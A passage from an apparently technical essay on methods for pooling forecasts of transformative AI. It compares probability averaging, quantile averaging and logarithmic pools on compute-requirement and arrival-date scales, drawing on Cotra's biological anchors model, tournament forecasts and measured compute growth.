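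Stating the prior f₀ makes the rule give the same answer on every scale. The generalised logarithmic pool in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* aggregates each forecaster's departure from the prior, which multiplies the product above by f₀(x)^(1−k). The exponents now total one, so the slopes cancel. With an invented exponential prior of mean 50 years, the pool in the example is exponential on both scales, with a rate of 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.09 per year and a mean of 11.1 years. The pool fails if the prior's mean is too short. At 9 years the rate is negative, so the curve rises for ever and cannot be rescaled to total one. According to *Combining probability distributions* (2015), logarithmic pooling gives a proper distribution only when such rescaling is possible.

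Besides giving the same answer on every scale, the ordinary logarithmic pool suits forecasts of dates because it gives the same result whether possibilities are ruled out before or after pooling, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows. Probability averaging lacks this property. Suppose ten years pass without the event in the example above. Updating the original probability average leaves 29% of the weight on the forecaster with the 10-year mean, while averaging the two updated forecasts puts 50% there.

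### Where the scale still matters

A scale-free pooling rule gives the same distribution on either scale, but people usually publish summary numbers as well. Quantiles are the same on either scale, because, as *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) notes in a standard result, applying a continuous increasing function to a quantity applies the same function to its quantiles. Means can change with the scale. For example, the invented forecasters A and B have lognormal forecasts with medians of 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP, and the probability average of their forecasts has a median of 10³¹ FLOP on either scale. Its mean on the linear scale is about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, a value with less than a 3% chance of being exceeded under the pooled forecast. Averaging the logarithm and converting back gives 10³¹ FLOP.

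The scale also matters before pooling starts, when the collector fills in each forecaster's curve between the elicited points. Forecaster A gives 10% at 10²⁶ FLOP and 50% at 10²⁸. At 10²⁷, a straight line between those points gives 14% on a linear axis and 30% on a logarithmic axis, while a lognormal curve gives 26%. An equal-weight average of two forecasters includes half of any error in one forecaster's interpolated value.

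Taylor and Meng faced this problem with forecasts of weekly Covid deaths, which came as 23 quantiles from 1% to 99%. They joined the quantiles with straight lines and extended each curve past the 99% quantile by the distance between the 97.5% and 99% quantiles. On forecaster A's distribution, this would end the curve at 1.7 times the 99% quantile. The same method applied to logarithms would end it at 3.7 times that quantile.

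Their slanted-line method, which they call angular combining, involves the scale more directly. To average at an angle θ, they draw the line

y = −tan θ × (x − c)

across all the forecasters' CDFs, find where it crosses each one, and average the crossing points both horizontally and vertically. Moving c along the axis traces out the whole pooled curve. An angle of 0° gives quantile averaging and 90° gives probability averaging.

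The slope of this line is a probability per unit of x, so the same angle means something different in years and in months. Taylor and Meng therefore choose a range that covers at least the middle 98% of every forecaster's distribution and rescale it to a length of one. The result then no longer depends on whether x is in years or months, but it still depends on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic, because a straight line on one is a curve on the other. Suppose a line crosses one forecaster's curve at 10 years and 60%, and another's at 40 years and 40%. The midpoint of these two crossings gives a 50% chance by 25 years on a linear axis and by 20 years on a logarithmic one.

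For the Covid data, the angle was fitted to past outcomes for 52 series: the United States, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The fitted angle scored an average of 51.5 (in deaths, lower is better), against 52.6 for probability averaging and 55.5 for quantile averaging. The median curve, which requires no fitted angle or choice of scale, also scored 51.5.

*Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* (Yu, Taylor and Meng) lets the slope vary along the curve, using lines that fan out from a few fixed points. Those points have horizontal coordinates, so the scale matters for this method too.

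### The most central distribution

Quantile averaging finds the distribution nearest to the forecasters' distributions in Wasserstein distance, measured along the axis. Probability averaging also finds a nearest distribution, for a distance that measures the vertical gaps between the curves:

d(F, G) = ∫ [F(x) − G(x)]² dx

This distance is the expected loss from reporting G when F is true, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a common way of grading a forecast distribution against the outcome. The most central G minimises the weighted sum of its distances from the forecasters' distributions. At each threshold x, the minimum is at the weighted mean of F₁(x), …, Fₙ(x), so the most central G is the probability average.

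Changing the scale affects the distance by altering how much each threshold counts in the integral. But the probability average is the best choice at every threshold separately, so it is still the best choice overall.

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves this for all kernel scores, a family of scoring rules built from a measure of distance between outcomes, which includes the CRPS and the Brier score for categories. The proof assumes a finite list of possible outcomes, of any length. The result does not hold for every good scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which grades a forecaster by the density they gave to the actual outcome, the most central distribution is the logarithmic pool. The distance behind that score is not symmetric, and measuring it in the opposite direction makes the probability average the most central.

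A central pool is a fair summary of a group's opinion, but it isn't necessarily accurate. Krüger also shows that under any kernel score, the probability average scores better than its members do on average, by an amount D that measures their disagreement. That disagreement also widens the pool, so the error implied by the pool's distribution is D higher than the members' average implied error, while its actual error is D lower than their average actual error. If the forecasters were right on average about their own accuracy, the pool is underconfident by 2D.

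### Wider pools and several humps

The table applies the scale-free rules to forecasters A and B, with equal weights, next to the two quantile averages.

| Rule | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Orders of magnitude from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10³¹ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 8.6 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4 × 10²⁹ | 10³¹ | 3 × 10³² | 2.9 |
| Logarithmic pool, weights ½ | 10²⁹ | 10³¹ | 10³³ | 4 |
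| Quantile averaging, logarithmic scale | 10²⁹ | 10³¹ | 10³³ | 4 |
| Quantile averaging, linear scale | 5 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10³³ | 5 × 10³⁵ | 4 |

All three scale-free rules put the median at 10³¹ FLOP. With two equally weighted forecasters, probability averaging and the geometric mean of odds always share a median, because probabilities that add up to one have odds that multiply to one. But the width of the combined forecast varies from 2.9 to 8.6 orders of magnitude depending on the rule, compared with 4 for each forecaster. A scale-free rule therefore avoids the choice of scale, but the choice of rule matters as much for the tails. The logarithmic pool gives exactly the same result as quantile averaging on the logarithmic scale, as it does for any two lognormal forecasts of equal width.

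Probability averaging in particular makes the pool too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that this happens when the individual forecasts are neither too wide nor too narrow. They illustrate it with a simulated quantity made of several random parts. Three forecasters each know one shared part and one private part, and each gives the correct distribution for that knowledge. The typical standard deviation of their forecasts is between 1.73 and 1.79. The probability average is wider, at 1.94, even though it draws on more information than any one forecaster has.

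The beta-transformed pool of Gneiting and Ranjan can narrow the probability average without making the result depend on the scale. It passes the averaged probability through a second curve with two adjustable parameters, B(w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)). In the simulation, it cut the standard deviation to 1.57. With both parameters set to 2, it would narrow the pool of A and B from 8.6 to 6.9 orders of magnitude. But the parameters have to be estimated from past forecasts and outcomes. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) does this for waiting times in weather forecasting, where outcomes arrive constantly, unlike those for transformative AI.

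Extra width is also not a flaw if the forecasters are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that probability averaging does well in practice because individual forecasts are often too narrow.

The humps are a weaker objection than they seem, because their number depends on the scale even though the probabilities do not. The probability average of A and B has humps at 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ when plotted against the logarithm of FLOP, and its density halfway between them is about a third of its height at the peaks. The same distribution has only one hump when plotted against FLOP, because density is probability per unit of the axis.

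The curve from probability averaging is nearly flat between the two forecasts, rising only from 45% at 10³⁰ FLOP to 55% at 10³² FLOP, so small changes in the weights move its median a long way. Raising A's weight from 50% to 60% lowers that median from 10³¹ to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a factor of about 30. The same change lowers the median of the logarithmic pool by a factor of 4. When forecasters are this far apart, the 10% and 90% quantiles describe the probability average better than its median does.

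## Pooling estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI

The best-known forecast of compute requirements, Cotra's report of July 2020, used probability averaging. Cotra wanted to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could measure that directly, so she used six hypotheses, most of them tied to a quantity in biology. She gave each one a probability distribution over FLOP and a weight, then took the weighted average of the distributions. One person weighed all six hypotheses, but the arithmetic is the same as for pooling the forecasts of six people.

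### Six hypotheses and their weights

Three of the hypotheses assume a neural network about ten times the size of a human brain, trained much as researchers trained networks in 2020. For these, Cotra multiplied three factors:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it does as much as a person does in a second. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs for each lesson. KP^α is the number of lessons, which grows with P, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶ and P on about 3 × 10¹⁴. H was her biggest source of uncertainty, because anything from one second to several years seemed plausible.

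She split that range into three bands, each three orders of magnitude wide, and spread the probability within each band evenly on a logarithmic scale. The shortest band runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds and has a median of 32 seconds, the geometric mean of its ends. Spreading the probability evenly over seconds would have given a median of about 500. The forecast therefore already used a logarithmic scale before any pooling.

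| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, lessons of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, lessons of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
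| Long horizon | Neural network, lessons of months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any hypothesis predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra trimmed the low ends of the distributions before pooling. Some included amounts of compute that companies had already used or could easily afford, and she reasoned that if those amounts were enough, someone would already have built a transformative model. She set the probability to zero below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, left it unchanged above 10²⁷, and reduced it by gradually smaller amounts in between. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime hypothesis and about 10% from the short-horizon one, and raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. She also treated the lost probability as a reason to give a hypothesis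 less weight.

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She treated the long-horizon hypothesis as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that it or something needing less compute would work. She put 10% on the requirement being higher than every hypothesis implied, and thought 25% defensible but 50% hard to defend.

Probability averaging can include that last 10% without specifying where it lies. Cotra drew an arbitrary hump on the right of the chart to represent it, and the hump's position did not affect her forecast of dates. Quantile averaging requires a position, because every component must have a value at every probability level. If the hump has a weight of 10%, moving it from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁵⁵ FLOP would raise the pooled median by one order of magnitude on the logarithmic scale and by ten on the linear scale.

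Cotra's pool puts 35% of its weight above the medium-horizon hypothesis and 35% below it, so the pool's median lies close to that hypothesis's own median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Averaging the six hypotheses' medians on the logarithmic scale, with the same weights but without the 10% not assigned to any of them, gives about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Averaging them on the linear scale gives about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, nearly all of it from the evolution hypothesis.

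Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, remarks that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the middle one would barely change the result. This is true when averaging orders of magnitude, because the lifetime median is 6.5 orders below the medium-horizon median and the evolution median is 6.5 orders above it, but it is not true when averaging plain FLOP.

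Averaging quantiles on the logarithmic scale, with equal weight on the short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses, produces a view that neither side holds. Their medians of 10³¹ and 10³⁸ average to 3 × 10³⁴, the median of the medium-horizon hypothesis. Their typical horizons, 32 seconds and one year, have a geometric mean of 8.8 hours, which is also the medium-horizon value. Cotra describes some people who expect low-compute training on short lessons to account for most of the compute, and others who expect a small share of very long lessons to account for most of it. These are rival theories, so averaging probabilities represents the disagreement better.

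### Distributions in use since 2025

Later models reused Cotra's distribution. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Tom Davidson's 2023 model started from her requirements, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and had a median arrival date of 2043, compared with her 2052. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, also takes its requirement for full automation from Cotra. The default is 10^36.5 FLOP, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

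GATE also uses a logarithmic scale for partial automation. Once training compute passes a starting level some orders of magnitude below the requirement, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If the starting level is six orders of magnitude below the requirement, each tenfold increase in compute automates a sixth of the tasks that were not yet automated at that level.

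By the end of 2025, some forecasters had dropped brain comparisons. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates the compute requirement by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Its developers argue that trends in measured performance are now better evidence than brain comparisons. The model still uses effective compute, which is training FLOP multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

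METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also avoids using task lengths, because small changes in how they are extrapolated can move the date by decades. It starts from an estimate that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research in January 2026, and assumes that this share follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The main uncertainty is the slope of the curve, since going from 50% to 73% automation takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute. These models all derive the requirement differently, but each measures the distance to it as a ratio.

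### Two invented forecasters

The hypothetical forecasters A and B have the same medians as before, but B is now less certain than A. A's median is 10²⁸ FLOP, with 5% and 95% quantiles of 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. B's median is 10³⁴ FLOP, with 5% and 95% quantiles of 10³⁰ and 10³⁸. Both distributions are lognormal and have equal weight. Suppose developers can afford a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, and that this amount grows tenfold every two years. The last column of the table gives the year the affordable amount reaches the median.

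| Forecast or pool | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Date of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ | 2028 |
| B (invented) | 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | 10³⁸ | 2040 |
| Quantile averaging, logarithmic scale | 10²⁸ | 10³¹ | 10³⁴ | 2034 |
| Quantile averaging, linear scale | 5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³³ | 5 × 10³⁷ | 2039 |
| Probability averaging | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10³⁷ | 2032 |
| Logarithmic pool, weights ½ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³¹ | 2030 |

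When A and B were equally certain, probability averaging and quantile averaging on the logarithmic scale had the same median, 10³¹. Now the median of the probability average is 10³⁰ FLOP, which is closer to A's, because A gives a 95% chance that the requirement is at or below this and B gives 5%, which average to 50%. The logarithmic pool moves further towards A because it gives four times the weight to a forecaster with half the spread. Quantile averaging on the logarithmic scale takes the midpoint of the medians regardless of how certain each forecaster is.

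A gives a 21% chance that the requirement is below 10²⁷ FLOP, which developers can already afford in this example. If no transformative model has appeared, that probability must be removed, as in Cotra's forecast. Epoch AI made the same kind of correction in 2023, for runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP. The method of removal affects the pooled forecast. If the collector removes the part of each forecast below 10²⁷, rescales each to total one and averages them with equal weights, the pooled median barely moves from 10³⁰. But A should lose weight, because it gave a fifth of its probability to something that did not happen, while B gave almost none. Averaging the forecasts first, then removing the part below 10²⁷ and rescaling, does this automatically. A's weight falls to 44%, and the pooled median rises to about 10³¹ FLOP, which moves the median arrival date from 2032 to 2034.

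### Logarithms of FLOP and calendar years

Quantile averaging on the logarithmic scale gives 2034, which is also the midpoint of 2028 and 2040. This follows from steady exponential growth. Suppose affordable compute is C₀ in year t₀ and takes T years to grow tenfold. It reaches a requirement of R FLOP in the year

t(R) = t₀ + T × (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C₀)

The date is the logarithm of R times a constant, plus another constant. Two functions related in that way represent the same scale, so averaging the logarithms of the requirements and converting the result to a date gives the same answer as converting first and averaging the dates. For A and B,

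½ × (2028 + 2040) = 2026 + 2 × [½ × (28 + 34) − 27] = 2034

The same holds at every probability level and for any weights. It also holds whatever year the calendar starts from, because t₀ is only an added constant. (Averaging the logarithms of waiting times is a different operation, and there the starting date does matter.)

Averaging plain FLOP also corresponds to a way of averaging dates. Under the same growth, R is proportional to 10^(t/T), so the quantity being averaged grows 3.2-fold with each year of delay, and the latest date dominates. When one forecast is far above the other, the pooled date is the later forecaster's date minus T × log₁₀(1/w), where w is that forecaster's weight. With equal weights, the pooled date is 0.6 years before B's date. Cutting B's weight to 10% moves the pooled date only to 2038. Someone who would never average dates this way has a reason not to average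 plain FLOP.

### When compute growth slows or stops

If growth in compute slows, each further order of magnitude takes longer than the one before, so the arrival date no longer rises linearly with the logarithm of FLOP. Compute then reaches the geometric mean of the estimates earlier than the average of the dates on which it reaches each estimate.

METR assumes such a slowdown. In its model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which the yearly factor falls from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. If compute follows that path from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, ignoring improvements in algorithms, it reaches A's median in 2028 and B's in 2054. The midpoint of those dates is 2041, but compute reaches 10³¹ FLOP, the pooled median on the logarithmic scale, in 2038. If growth sped up instead, the midpoint would come before the date when compute reaches the pooled median.

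A ceiling causes a worse break. Suppose affordable compute follows the original path but stops for good at 10³³ FLOP. A is almost certain that this is enough, and B gives it a 34% chance. The pools then disagree on whether transformative AI arrives at all:

| Method | Chance that compute ever reaches the requirement |
|---|---|
| Averaging quantiles of log FLOP | 86% |
| Averaging probabilities | 67% |
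| Averaging quantiles of FLOP | 39% |
| Averaging quantiles of dates | 34% |

Averaging dates gives B's answer, because B's date is "never" above the 34% level, and the average of 2030 and never is never. Averaging probabilities gives 67% whether one pools the requirements or the dates, because converting FLOP to years only relabels the axis. Cotra similarly kept in the pool a 10% chance that the requirement exceeded every hypothesis, and assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case.

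Some current models include ceilings. *GATE*, for example, limits hardware to 10²³ FLOP per dollar per year by default, five orders of magnitude above its starting value for 2025. In the example, B's median is seven orders of magnitude above what developers can afford, so better hardware alone would not reach it under that limit.

Averaging the logarithms of compute requirements gives the same date as averaging arrival dates only if the forecasters expect compute to grow at the same rate. Suppose A expects compute to grow tenfold every two years and B expects it to grow tenfold every four years. Their arrival dates are 2028 and 2054, which average to 2041. Averaging the logarithms of their requirements and using the average growth time of three years gives 2038. Forecasters who disagree about both requirements and growth should each convert their own requirement to a date before anyone pools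 the estimates.

### The measured growth of compute

The example's assumed growth of tenfold every two years, or 3.2-fold (0.5 orders of magnitude) a year, is slower than the recent trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year since 2020. The assumed starting level of 10²⁷ FLOP is a little high, since the largest known run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the assumed rate, this factor of two shifts every date by about seven months and leaves the gaps between the pools unchanged.

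There are reasons to expect the 5-fold trend to slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from companies making their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Epoch AI also notes that the leading laboratories have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue once they hold most of them.

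The requirements of A and B are for a fixed set of algorithms, so better algorithms also bring the dates forward. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, from 3.6-fold growth in compute and 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The table shows how many years after 2026 compute reaches each median at four growth rates.

| Growth per year | A | B | Log scale | Linear scale | Probability averaging |
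|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (new AI chips) | 2.5 | 17.6 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| 3.2× (assumed) | 2.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 13.4 | 6.0 |
| 5× (frontier training runs) | 1.4 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| 10.7× (effective compute) | 1.0 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 2.9 |

The two quantile averages always differ by a factor of 500 in FLOP, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. In years, the gap is 2.7 times as long as compute takes to grow tenfold. The gap is 6.8 years in the first row and 2.6 in the last, so the choice of scale matters most to people who expect slow growth.

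### The tournament's inputs in Cotra's model

Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) show how much the growth assumptions can matter. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks to humanity, including superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions covered inputs to Cotra's model: the price of computing, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of algorithms. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaced Cotra's own values for these inputs with the superforecasters' median answers.

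| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar (2025; 2024 for superforecasters) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run (2025; 2024 for superforecasters) | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

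With these inputs, the model's median date moved to about 2090. Cotra's own median was 2050 in her 2020 estimate and 2040 in her 2022 update. The chance that enough compute would be available by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. The most aggressive tournament inputs gave a median of about 2065, and the most conservative gave a median after 2100. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

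Hadshar held Cotra's distribution over training FLOP fixed because the tournament had no question about it. All of the shift came from how fast developers would approach the requirement. The superforecasters' price and spending figures together imply that affordable compute grows tenfold about every nine years. At that rate, the 2.7 orders of magnitude between the linear and logarithmic pooled medians of A and B amount to about 25 years instead of about five.

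The superforecasters did not forecast 2090 themselves. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The superforecasters might well have rejected Cotra's model or her distribution if asked.

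Growth since then has been faster than the slow inputs assumed. The superforecasters' price and spending forecasts imply a largest training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, a twentieth of the size of Grok 4. Their spending forecast for 2024 was already too low when Hadshar compared it with estimates from 2023. Cotra's inputs were also too slow. She and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Astral Codex Ten reports 10.7-fold growth. They fell short mostly because they underestimated progress in algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, putting the measured rates into Davidson's model moves its date for general AI from 2043 to 2030.

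Hadshar also ran the tournament's inputs through Epoch AI's 2023 model, which estimates the compute requirement from language model performance instead of biology. The median moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' answers and to 2052 with the experts'. The growth inputs delay the date by many years with either distribution of requirements.

### Arguments for the logarithmic scale

One argument for averaging the logarithms of compute requirements is that compute grows multiplicatively. Training costs for frontier models grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, and the product, 5.2, is close to the measured growth in training compute. When compute grows by a constant factor each year, averaging logarithms is the same as averaging calendar years, so anyone who would average dates should average logarithms of FLOP. The argument is strong for requirements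 that compute could reach within a few years, while the trend is likely to hold. It is weaker for B, whose median is seven orders of magnitude away, because growth could slow or stop long before compute reaches it.

Another argument for the logarithmic scale is that forecasters think in factors of ten. Cotra did so at every step, from the horizons to the genome hypothesis, where she allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side for the number of parameters. Her requirement is a product, so an estimate of H that is 100 times too high makes the total 100 times too high. Many of the tournament's forecasters also reasoned in multiples, starting from the cost of current projects and applying a modest multiplier. Averaging on a logarithmic scale treats an error of a given factor the same in either direction. This argument doesn't settle whether to average quantiles at all,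 because the midpoint on a logarithmic scale can be a value nobody believes, as in the horizon example.

The main reply is that companies pay for compute in dollars, so the estimates should be averaged in dollars. At Cotra's figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, A's median requirement would cost $2.6 billion and B's $2.6 quadrillion, more than 20 years of world output. The average of the two costs is half of B's figure. That average would be the right one for someone who had to pay the full cost whatever it turned out to be, but nobody is in that position, because a developer who can't afford the compute does not train the model.

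A developer with a fixed budget needs to know the chance that the budget is enough. At the same price, $26 billion buys 10²⁹ FLOP. Forecaster A gives a 79% chance that this is enough, and forecaster B gives 2%. Averaging the probabilities gives 41%, while averaging the quantiles gives 14% on the logarithmic scale and 3% on the linear scale. If the developer thinks one of the two forecasters is right and can't tell which, 41% is the correct figure. Averaging the costs themselves would not give this figure on either scale.

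The money available also limits how long this multiplicative growth can continue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing 4-fold a year, so budgets are currently growing multiplicatively. But capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and the world's output is about $110 trillion, so total spending can grow by at most about two orders of magnitude. Most of the seven orders of magnitude between 10²⁷ FLOP and B's median would have to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

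## Calendar years, waiting times and the starting date

Anyone who averages arrival dates on a logarithmic scale has to choose a date to count from, because dates lack the obvious zero that compute requirements have, where zero FLOP means no computation. When forecasters disagree widely, the choice of starting date can move the pooled date by decades.

### Dates and durations

The distinction between interval and ratio scales comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, written after a British committee had spent seven years arguing over whether sensations such as loudness could be measured. The paper also describes two looser scales. Numbers on football shirts are only labels, so they can be swapped freely. Numbers for the hardness of minerals can change in any way that keeps the minerals in order.

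Calendar dates are on an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius. The Islamic calendar counts from 622 and has lunar years about 3% shorter than solar ones, so converting Gregorian dates to it changes both the zero and the unit. Waiting times are on a ratio scale, where only the unit can change. A wait of zero is zero in both years and days, and a 20-year wait is twice as long as a 10-year wait in either unit.

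Stevens allowed means on both interval and ratio scales, but logarithms only on ratio scales. The difference between two logarithms depends on the ratio of the numbers, and the ratio between two calendar years depends on the calendar. The year 2126 is 4.7% larger than 2030 on the Gregorian calendar and 6.8% larger on the Islamic calendar. Counted from 2026, the waits until those years are 100 and 4 years, and the first is 25 times the second in any unit.

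Averaging logarithms requires a ratio scale, which excludes calendar years but does not determine the starting date. Subtracting any fixed date from an arrival date gives a duration, which is on a ratio scale. Years since 1956 and years since 2026 both qualify, but averaging their logarithms gives different arrival dates.

### One pair of forecasts and many starting dates

Suppose that in 2026 two forecasters give medians of 2030 and 2126 for the arrival of transformative AI, so their median waiting times are 4 and 100 years. Their forecasts have equal weight.

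| Quantity to average | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 2030 | 2126 | 2078 |
| Waiting time from 2026 | 4 | 100 | 2078 |
| Logarithm of calendar year | log 2030 | log 2126 | 2077.4 |
| Logarithm of waiting time from 2026 | log 4 | log 100 | 2046 |

The linear averages agree because the arithmetic mean gives the same calendar date whatever the starting date. Averaging the logarithms of the calendar years gives almost the same date as the linear scale, which could mislead an analyst into thinking that the scale hardly matters for dates. Averaging the logarithms of the waiting times gives a date 32 years earlier.

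A short formula explains both results. If the starting date is s and the forecasters give dates a and b, the logarithmic average is

pooled date = s + √[(a − s)(b − s)]

Write m for the midpoint of the two dates and h for half the gap between them. The product under the root then equals (m − s)² − h², so

pooled date = s + √[(m − s)² − h²]

When s lies far in the past, this is close to m − h²/[2(m − s)]. With m = 2078 and h = 48, counting from year zero gives a correction of 2,304 ÷ 4,156, or about 0.55 years, and a pooled date of 2077.4. The correction grows as s moves later, and when s reaches the early forecaster's date of 2030, the pooled date is also 2030. An analyst can therefore get any pooled median from 2030 up to 2078 by choosing the starting date.

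| Starting date | Waiting times (years) | Pooled median on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Year zero | 2030 and 2126 | 2077 |
| 1900 | 130 and 226 | 2071 |
| 1956 | 74 and 170 | 2068 |
| 1970 | 60 and 156 | 2067 |
| 2020 | 10 and 106 | 2053 |
| 2026 | 4 and 100 | 2046 |
| 2029 | 1 and 97 | 2039 |

Some of these starting dates can enter a calculation by accident. Common spreadsheet software stores dates as days counted from 1900, and Unix computers store them as seconds counted from the start of 1970. Averaging the logarithms of the stored dates and converting back would give 2071 in the spreadsheet and 2067 on the Unix machine.

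The last row also shows how the pooled median changes as time passes. Suppose it is 2029, transformative AI has not arrived, and the two forecasters still give 2030 and 2126. If the analyst counts waiting time from the day of the forecast, pooling every January from 2026 to 2029 would have given medians of 2046, 2044, 2042 and 2039, although neither forecaster changed a date. On 1 January 2030 the early forecaster's wait is zero, so the pooled median is 2030.

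Some movement of the pooled date towards the present is reasonable, although it looks inconsistent, because forecasters who keep their dates have received new information. By 2029, three of the four years before the early forecaster's median have passed without the event. Ruling out those years removes probability from the left of the distribution and pushes the median later. If the median is still 2030, something else, perhaps fast progress in the meantime, has offset this shift.

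The size of the movement is harder to defend. In the final year the pooled median drops by nine years, to a date that only the early forecaster thinks likely. The late forecaster, who still puts a 50% chance on arrival after 2126, no longer influences the pooled median.

### Forecasts with a constant hazard rate

There is one kind of forecast for which counting from the present causes no such trouble. If a forecaster believes in a constant hazard rate λ, the chance that the event has not happened after t years is e^(−λt). Suppose u years have already passed without the event. The chance of waiting at least t more years is then

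e^(−λ(u + t)) ÷ e^(−λu) = e^(−λt)

The forecaster's median date moves one year later with every year that passes, so the median wait stays the same as it was at the beginning. Statisticians call a distribution with this property memoryless.

Take again the two invented forecasters with constant hazard rates of 10% and 1% per year, whose mean waits are 10 and 100 years. A constant rate makes the quantile at level p equal to the mean wait times −ln(1 − p), so the median is 0.693 times the mean. The two medians are 6.9 and 69.3 years. With equal weights, four ways of pooling give four different medians:

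- **Averaging quantiles on the linear scale.** At every level p, both quantiles contain the same factor −ln(1 − p), so the pool is exponential with a mean of (10 + 100) ÷ 2 = 55 years. Its median is 0.693 × 55 = 38.1 years.
- **Averaging quantiles on the logarithmic scale.** The common factor again comes out, and the pooled mean is √(10 × 100) = 31.6 years. The median is 21.9 years.
- **Averaging probabilities.** The median is the t at which ½ (e^(−t/10) + e^(−t/100)) equals ½. Writing y for e^(−t/100) turns this into y¹⁰ + y = 1, whose solution is y = 0.835. The median is −100 × ln 0.835, or 18.0 years.
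- **Averaging hazard rates.** The average rate is 5.5% per year, which gives a median of 0.693 ÷ 0.055 = 12.6 years. The logarithmic pool gives the same result, because the square root of e^(−0.1t) × e^(−0.01t) is e^(−0.055t).

The table also gives the outer quantiles. It includes the median remaining wait if the pooled distribution is updated after ten years without the event.

| Pool | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Median remaining wait after ten years |
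|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles, linear scale | 5.8 | 38.1 | 126.6 | 38.1 |
| Quantiles, logarithmic scale | 3.3 | 21.9 | 72.8 | 21.9 |
| Probabilities | 2.0 | 18.0 | 160.9 | 36.7 |
| Hazard rates (logarithmic pool) | 1.9 | 12.6 | 41.9 | 12.6 |

Three of the pools are exponential, like the individual forecasts, so the remaining wait has the same distribution however much time has passed. An analyst who pooled the same two people's updated forecasts in 2036 would get the same median wait as in 2026, so the predicted date would be ten years later. Averaging on the logarithmic scale keeps this property only if the analyst counts from the day of the forecast. Counting from 1956, 70 years before the forecast, gives a pooled median of 33.5 years from 2026, compared with 21.9 when counting from 2026, and the pool is no longer exponential.

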